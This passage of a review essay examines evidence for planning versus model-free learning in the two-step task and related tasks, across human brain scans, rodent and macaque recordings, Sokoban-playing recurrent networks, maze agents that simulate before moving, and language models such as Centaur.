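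*Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023), by Feher da Silva and colleagues, disputes the model-free part of that mixture. It identifies flaws in earlier reports of combined signals and concludes that these flaws probably produced spurious results. Using analyses they consider more appropriate, the researchers found no evidence of model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum.

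If they are right, the human signal is closer to the one in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network, whose simulated prediction errors matched only those of the model-based reference algorithm. The human signal would also be consistent with the mouse recordings, in which dopamine responses depended on inferred values. But latent-state inference with stored action values would explain such a signal as well as planning would.

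Feher da Silva and colleagues also tested the common assumption that people use model-free learning by default and plan only when the extra reward justifies the effort. Instructions that led to more correct model-based behavior reduced mental effort, which is hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between effort and reward. Effort may have fallen because people who understand the task can turn its structure into an easy rule and so don't need to plan on every trial.

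### Future states in people's brains

Researchers at New York University and Columbia University tested whether people look ahead by searching for signs of the upcoming state in the brains of 20 people as they made their first choice.

Each trial of their task began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to pictures of body parts, and the other face and tool always led to scenes. Participants then chose between two pictures, each with a slowly changing chance of winning money. As in the spaceship task of Kool and colleagues, a planner can apply what it learned on trials that began with one pair to trials that begin with the other. The participants did so, although a win had a larger effect when the next trial began with the same pair.

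A person could still produce that behavior without looking ahead. After a win among the scenes, for instance, they could immediately credit both the face and the tool that lead there. They would then only need to compare stored values to make the next choice.

The second-stage pictures showed body parts or scenes, which activate different regions of the visual system. On a quarter of the trials, gray boxes replaced these pictures, so the researchers could look for activity related to the expected category without the person seeing it. People whose choices were more model-based showed more activity for the category they had chosen than for the one they had not (P = 0.036). The relationship remained when the researchers analyzed only trials that followed a visit to the same second-stage category.

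The same people tended to show weaker model-free prediction errors in the striatum (r = −0.73). Each first choice always led to the same category, so the appearance of the second stage should not surprise a model-based learner. Activity that tracked a model-free error at that moment was therefore a fairly specific sign of model-free learning. This activity was in the putamen, in the upper part of the striatum, so it does not directly contradict the negative result for the ventral striatum.

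Latent-state inference is a weak explanation for these scans, because the task had no single hidden variable that determined all the reward probabilities, and a fixed rule does not require a person to activate the category that comes next. However, fMRI is too slow to show whether that activity came before the decision or just after it. A person could choose by a stored rule and then expect a scene, much as the recurrent "cortex" of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues predicts an observation only after an action. The evidence is also a correlation across only 20 people. It suggests that people who choose in a model-based way tend to represent the coming state, but it does not show that this representation determines their choice.

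A successor representation could produce the same activity as well, since a person could retrieve the expected category from stored predictions.

### The rat hippocampus

The hippocampus is a natural place to look for planning because its neurons represent an animal's location, and sometimes places the animal might visit next. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* describes a 2017 experiment that adapted the two-step task for rats. The researchers used muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, to temporarily silence either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Silencing either region reduced the rats' model-based control, as estimated by models fitted to their choices.

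This is causal evidence that the two regions contribute to the behavior, which a brain scan alone cannot provide. But "model-based" again refers to a fitted model of choices. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* explains that the rat task kept the transitions fixed and reversed the reward probabilities without warning, so a fixed rule for each case would work there too.

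Silencing the hippocampus reduced model-based control in rats. It may have prevented them from considering where their actions would lead, or it may have made them worse at remembering where recent rewards had occurred, which would also impair latent-state inference. The result does not distinguish between these explanations. The finding that orbitofrontal value signals support learning instead of choice does not distinguish between them either, because planning and latent-state inference both require learning from outcomes.

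Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in the Hippocampus*, recorded 15,361 hippocampal units from four rats trained on the task. Many units responded differently at the same port depending on how the rat had got there. For example, one unit was active during a reward at the right-hand outcome port only if the rat had first chosen the right-hand choice port, which usually led there.

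Venditto and colleagues then estimated which first choice the hippocampus was representing during two one-second periods between trials, one just after the rat entered the outcome port and one just before it started the next trial. After a common transition with a reward, or a rare transition without one, the activity favored the choice the rat had just made. After the other two combinations, it favored the alternative. The transition-outcome interaction therefore appeared in brain activity before the rat made its next choice.

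A latent-state learner would favor the same actions after the same events. If the hippocampus only held the rat's next choice in memory, its activity would follow this pattern whether the rat had planned the choice or used a fixed rule. Between trials, however, the activity alternated between representing the outcome port the rat had just visited paired with one possible first choice and the same port paired with the other. This is harder to explain with a fixed rule that maps the better port to an action, because such a rule doesn't need information about these pairings, while a planner does.

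Even so, the activity just after an outcome could reflect a process that assigns credit to the actions that might have led there, rather than the rat looking ahead from an action to its result. Venditto and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus links choices with outcomes at that point and retrieves the information before the next trial. The rat would then partly evaluate its next choice before having to make it.

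### Recordings from macaques

Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded 661 neurons in two macaques during a version of the original task. The neurons were in the anterior cingulate cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and two parts of the striatum, the caudate and the putamen. Common transitions occurred on 70 percent of trials. Each of the four second-stage options gave a high, medium or low reward, and the level could change every five to nine trials, independently of the other options.

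In simulations, model-based planning yielded 1.30 units of reward per trial, model-free learning yielded 1.24, and random choice yielded about 1.00. The monkeys' choices fitted a mixture of planning and model-free learning, in which planning dominated.

All four regions carried information about rewards and transitions, the anterior cingulate cortex most strongly. During the first choice of the next trial, its activity also reflected the combination of the previous trial's choice, transition and reward, which is the information a subject needs to produce the transition-outcome interaction. About 30 percent of its neurons encoded model-based estimates of an option's value but not model-free ones, and 18 percent encoded both. A significant number of its neurons encoded the model-based estimates 280 milliseconds before the options appeared. Miranda and colleagues describe their results as new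 evidence of prospective planning in single neurons.

Caudate neurons showed a different effect. After a common transition, they encoded the value of the chosen option more positively than that of the unchosen one. After a rare transition, this relationship reversed within a few hundred milliseconds. The reversal makes sense if the monkey knew that it had arrived where the other option usually leads. But it happened after the choice, so although it shows knowledge of the transitions, it doesn't show that the monkey used this knowledge to choose.

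Because the rewards changed independently, a good outcome in one second-stage state was not evidence of a poor one in the other. Inferring a single two-valued latent state was therefore a less natural strategy for the monkeys than for the mice. The monkeys could still have used it, since Akam and colleagues had shown that a learner that wrongly assumes such a state can behave much like a planner in the original task. A monkey could also have tracked several hidden reward levels and learned a response to each common pattern.

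Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the apparently model-based signals might reflect predictions about hidden states that a model-free system then uses as inputs, as in the network of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues. They note that the monkeys' extensive training before the recordings may have allowed them to develop representations of hidden states. Their analysis compared model-based values with model-free ones, so a neuron that followed the values of a latent-state learner could have counted as model-based.

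The transitions also stayed fixed throughout the experiment. Unlike the recordings from the mouse anterior cingulate cortex, these recordings therefore cannot easily separate a response to the chosen picture from anticipation of the state it usually leads to.

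## Evidence for planning in artificial networks

Researchers can record only a small fraction of an animal's neurons and can intervene in its brain only coarsely. In an artificial network, they can read the activity of every unit, change it by an exact amount and inspect the weights. They can also train the network on a more demanding task than the two-step task. When the transitions in the two-step task are fixed, a network can do well using a belief about the latent state and a stored rule, but some other tasks vary too much for a stored rule to work.

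Model-free training does not give a network a separate model of the task, so testing such a network for planning calls for a definition that does not require one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) defines a planning agent as one that forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Observing the agent's moves is not enough to check all three conditions, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's activity.

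### The behavioral case in Sokoban

The experiments used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The standard training set has 900,000 levels, and the test levels are different, so a network cannot succeed by memorizing solutions. Wang and colleagues had suggested that varied training of this kind might produce more explicitly model-based control than the two-step task did.

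In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. They arranged its units in a grid, with each position corresponding to one square of the board. Their best version has three layers and runs all of them three times before every move, with each run called a tick.

Guez and colleagues argued from its behavior that the network plans. It learned from relatively little data, generalized well, and solved more levels when it had extra time. An experimenter gives it this time by adding "thinking steps", in which the network sees the same board again and its moves are not carried out. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent.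 The increase was larger on levels with longer solutions.

If a network performs better when it runs for extra ticks before moving, that is stronger evidence of planning than a stay-probability plot, because a simple stored rule would give the same answer however many ticks the network ran. But it is not conclusive, because a complicated set of learned heuristics could also take several ticks to settle on a move, for example while information spreads from one side of the board to the other.

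### Reading and changing the network's plans

Bush and colleagues trained their own network of this design and guessed what form a plan might take. For each square, they looked for two facts about the future:

- **The agent's route.** Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction?
- **The boxes' routes.** Will the agent push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction?

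The five possible answers to each question are the four directions and "never". To test whether the network's activity contained the answers, the researchers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of activity. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. With 160 adjustable parameters, it had little capacity to compute a route itself.

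The probes predicted the agent's future behavior far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the network's activity. Adding activity from neighboring squares improved the predictions very little, which suggests that the network represents the agent's plan for each square at the matching position.

The predictions for all the squares together usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a planning method that works from both ends of a problem. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

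These observations come from individual levels, but Bush and colleagues also tested the agent across 1,000 episodes. They made it wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plans matched its later behavior increasingly well over those ticks.

To test whether the plans influenced behavior, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the probe's pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares success rates over 200 levels of each type with those for patterns from untrained, random probes.

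| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked fairly often, with large differences between probes, so merely disturbing the network can push it off the short route. The trained patterns worked much more reliably. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the intervention did more than alter the next move.

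Saved copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training show that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only when the probes could read its plans well. The behavioral and internal signs of planning are therefore linked, though only by correlation.

The evidence is weakest for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans. A network could replace a bad route with a better one without predicting and comparing the results of both.

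### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which they define as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found strong evidence of plans. On hard levels, a probe could predict the direction of box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Changing the activity that the probe used redirected the agent as intended in 49.3 percent of cases, or 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them.

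Other probes were much less effective for changing behavior. One probe predicted fairly well which box the agent would move next (an accuracy score of 74 out of 100), but changing the corresponding activity had the intended effect only 5.5 percent of the time. Information that a probe can detect may therefore have little influence on what the network does.

The researchers found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and they concluded with low confidence that it did not search, as they define the term. However, the agent sometimes moved in circles before continuing, and its plan changed 60 percent faster during these cycles than at other times. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, but circling still makes sense if it gives the network time to find a better plan.

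Members of the same team later examined the weights themselves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plans in a simple form. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. A high number in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The network builds a route in four steps:

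1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of route beside them.
2. Other filters extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker filters allow the route to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension. The same filters can carry these values back along the route and erase one that leads to a dead end.
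4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The filters in the second step contain part of a transition model. For example, the filter for pushing right activates the square where the box would land. A fixed rule for the two-step task contains no such model, because it maps beliefs directly to actions.

Several interventions support this account. The researchers identified 59 channels that store routes and 37 that do not. Erasing what the route channels had retained from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other channels. Doing this to only 37 randomly chosen route channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of route channels does not explain the difference. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

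They also made the filters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks with different random seeds.

This account partly answers the question about evaluation. Obstacles weaken a route, targets strengthen it, and competing routes suppress one another. But the network does not seem to calculate each route's total reward, since the values in its channels do not reflect the penalty for each step. It tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. This is still planning, even if the network never scores complete plans, because it computes where its moves would lead and selects moves on that basis.

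The Sokoban network's design probably makes planning easier to learn. Its grid matches the board, and its filters apply the same rule at every square. The 48 LSTM units in the two-step networks had no such layout. The whole board is also visible, so the network does not have to infer a latent state from rewards. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in the game Mini PacMan, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

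These methods depend heavily on a good guess about the form of a plan. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, but withheld the earlier results. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings by Bush and colleagues, although they missed the bidirectional planning. Other AI research systems recovered between 6 and 19 percent of the findings, apparently because they chose unsuitable probe targets early on. Failing to find a plan with a probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has none.

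### A network that can simulate before it moves

Another approach is to give a network the means to plan and see whether it learns to use them. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a network of 100 gated recurrent units to navigate small mazes. At each step, the network could either move or simulate a sequence of up to eight moves, called a rollout.

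The walls and the hidden goal changed every episode. After first reaching the goal, the agent restarted from random positions and tried to return as many times as possible before the 20-second episode ended. A move took 400 milliseconds and a rollout took 120 milliseconds, so planning left less time to earn rewards.

The network's design included the option of performing a rollout and specified its form. At each simulated step, the network sampled a move from its current action probabilities and predicted where that move would lead. The rollout ended when it reached the predicted goal or after eight moves, and the network then received the simulated moves and the result as input. Training determined what the network predicted, when it performed a rollout, and how the result affected its next choice.

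The training objective required the network to predict its next location and the location of the goal, as well as to maximize reward. The experiment therefore does not show that model-free learning alone would produce a world model or a method for simulating with it.

After training, with the weights frozen, rollouts made up about 30 percent of the network's steps. Jensen and colleagues tested in several ways whether these rollouts guided its choices:

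- **Number of rollouts.** When they forced the network to perform more rollouts after it had first found the goal, it needed fewer moves to return. The improvement continued up to at least 15 rollouts. It was much smaller when the network did not receive the results, so the extra computation alone did not explain it.
- **Result of a rollout.** With the same history beforehand, a rollout that reached the goal made its first simulated move more likely, while one that missed the goal made that move less likely.
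- **Timing.** The network earned less reward when the researchers prevented rollouts or shuffled when they occurred.

These tests show planning clearly, because the predicted result of an action changes whether the network takes it. The two-step networks' choices could not show planning, because a learner that applied a stored rule to its belief about the latent state would have made the same choices.

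Jensen and colleagues also compared the network with 94 people who played the same game. The network was more likely to perform a rollout when people thought for longer, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.186). It fell to 0.070 after the researchers accounted for distance to the goal, so much of the match arises because both the network and people spend more time planning when the goal is far away. Thinking time is therefore only indirect evidence of what a person is calculating.

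Similar sequences of activity, called replays, occur in the rat hippocampus. In recordings from a changing maze, replays usually avoided walls and passed through the goal more often than expected by chance. The rats' next move matched the first replayed move more often when the replay reached the goal. But the researchers could not repeat their causal test in rats, and the rats may already have been likely to choose that move before the replay began.

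Thinking earns no reward and doesn't change the environment, so it isn't obvious why reward training would lead a network to think. Hanna and Corrado (2025) prove in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* that whether thinking emerges depends on the agent's policy when training begins. In their theory, a thinking step is equivalent to improving the policy before acting, so an agent needs some initial ability that thinking can draw on. Jensen and colleagues gave their agent this ability through rollouts and prediction training, while a language model can acquire it by learning from text.

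### Language models on the two-step task

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. An experimenter can test it on the two-step task by describing the task in words, asking for a choice, and adding the outcome to the text before the next trial. The weights stay fixed, as they do in the frozen-weights test of a recurrent network.

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) reported that GPT-3, an early large language model, showed "signatures of model-based reinforcement learning". *CogBench* (2024) turned the task used in that study into a standard test of "model-basedness", with 20 trials per run and usually 100 runs per model. These models are now old, but researchers still face the same two problems of interpretation.

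Simpler strategies can produce the signature of model-based behavior. *CogBench* treats choices as model-based if they reflect the second-stage state and reward of the previous trial. The reward-as-cue strategy uses the same information without planning. Latent-state inference also depends on where rewards occurred, so it would pass the test.

The other problem is that the two-step task is well known, so a language model may have read descriptions of it, including how a planner responds to a reward after a rare transition. Binz and Schulz raised the same concern about the written puzzles in their study. GPT-3 often gave humanlike answers to famous puzzles, but small changes could make it answer incorrectly. In one logic puzzle about four cards, changing only the order of the cards made it choose the wrong ones.

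Binz and Schulz also used tasks that a program generates trial by trial, because a model cannot have memorized the outcomes of a new session. The model could still follow a rule it learned from descriptions of the task. Changing the story and the names of the options would make the task harder to recognize. Reversing the transitions during the session would be a stronger test, as it is with animals.

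### Prediction errors inside a language model

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of the language model Llama 3 70B. In the paper's simplified two-step task, going left always led to one state and going right to the other, and a second choice then determined the reward. The model played 100 sessions of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes, and often found the best sequence of actions.

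The researchers compared three models of its choices. Q-learning fit best. It is a model-free method that learns the value of actions, including the later rewards they lead to. Its fit score was 2,729, where lower is better, compared with 2,864 for a version that considered only immediate reward. A model that repeated earlier choices fit much worse.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a set of simpler features. One feature about halfway through the language model rose and fell with the prediction errors of the Q-learning model (r = 0.58). Switching it off made the language model perform worse and choose less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature least related to prediction errors did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's.

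This is causal evidence that the model uses a signal resembling a prediction error, even though it was trained only to predict text. It does not show that the model learns without planning, because model-based learners use prediction errors too. Demircan and colleagues did not include a model-based learner in their comparison. Their task also had no rare transitions, so it could not produce the transition-outcome interaction.

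In another experiment, the model read a sequence of states generated by a random walk on a graph, with no rewards. Some of its features resembled a successor representation, which stores predictions of future states. A language model could use such predictions in the two-step task instead of planning before every choice.

Looking for plans inside a language model also requires controls. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict words or parts of words a model would produce later. On ordinary text, the probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight positions ahead they did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. This control helps distinguish planning for a particular task from the general predictability of text. In the two-step task, a comparable experiment would probe the network's activity before the first choice for the expected second-stage state,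 then change that prediction and test whether the choice also changed.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025 to predict human behavior. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, including versions of the two-step task. Centaur predicted people's choices well even when the two-step task's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets. In simulations, it also reproduced the range of model-based and model-free behavior that people show.

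Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that this success is weak evidence of how Centaur produces its choices. Centaur is trained to agree with people, so close agreement is expected whatever calculation it uses. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar criticism, describing Centaur as a step toward a model of behavior without cognition.

To support their argument, Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models information about the two-step task through retrieval, which adds material from a stored file to the model's input. They measured how well each model predicted human choices. A score of 0 means perfect prediction, and guessing between the two options gives 0.69.

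| System | Average prediction error per choice |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval | 0.58 |
| Hybrid model-based and model-free learner | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's extra training | 0.63 |

The models with retrieval came close to Centaur without training on human choices. However, the retrieved material included information about the reward on the current trial, which a person does not have when choosing. When the researchers removed it, the score rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, close to the score for guessing. They also estimated these models' probabilities from repeated answers but took Centaur's directly from the model, and they caution that the results are not directly comparable. The experiment is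 therefore poor evidence that ordinary language models can match Centaur.

More generally, a model could predict choices well by planning, by following a simpler strategy, or by using regularities learned from many participants. Centaur was trained on the two-step task. The magic carpet test changed the task's story but kept its structure, so it could not rule out that Centaur had learned a rule for that structure.

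Da Pelo and colleagues also score Centaur on whether it contains the mechanisms that theories of human learning propose. They give it no credit for learning from feedback, partly because its weights stay fixed during the task. They also give it no credit for model-based evaluation, because it has no explicit calculation with transition probabilities. These scores may be reasonable for judging how closely Centaur's design follows those theories, but they do not show what it computes. Recurrent networks can learn through their activity while their weights stay fixed, and the Sokoban network learned part of a transition model that its designers had not built in.

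Researchers could better test language models by fitting a wider range of strategies to the models' choices, including reward-as-cue learners, latent-state learners, and simple rules such as repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) adds such rules to the hybrid model of human choices. As with animals, though, a good fit would not show which calculation produced the choices.

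### Why capable agents must contain a model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, where a model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can see its current state, can get from any state to any other, receives a goal as an input, and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.

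A goal can consist of several steps in order, and the number of steps is its depth. The main assumption is that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate.

The proof shows how to recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose action A leads to state a with probability 0.8. An experimenter could ask the agent to take A 100 times and let it choose whether to reach state a at most k times or more than k times. A good agent will pursue "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. It will switch at about k = 80, which reveals that the probability is about 0.8.

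If P is the true probability and P̂ the recovered estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 for an agent that can handle 11-step goals, and about 0.06 for one that can handle 101-step goals. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about its environment, no matter how it learned.

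Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered accurate transition probabilities on average, and the errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to the two-step networks, because they pursued a single goal, reward, and could not see which second-stage state was better. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything, and weakens the requirement that the agent be general. But an agent still has to show some range of abilities, and success at the two-step task alone requires very little knowledge of the transitions.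 Choosing A when a is better is correct whether A leads to a on 60 percent of trials or 90 percent, provided that B leads to b just as often, so an experimenter could not recover the exact probability from this rule.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perform perfectly on goals it must achieve with its next action even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. It only needs to know which action is best for each goal. An agent needs a model when it has to achieve goals over several steps.

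Even when the theorem applies, it proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model for planning, as Richens and colleagues state. For example, an agent could use an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities by looking up its actions for enough goals. Whoever prepared the table may have planned, but the agent could look up an action without working out where it leads.

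Interventions like those in Sokoban can test whether an agent uses the information it contains. Richens and colleagues warn that this evidence can be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a change in its internal model assumes that it has such a model. The objection has less force when researchers measure the response instead of assuming it, and some of the Sokoban interventions did fail. Changing the network's representation of its next box rarely changed its moves, whereas changing the planned route of a box often did.
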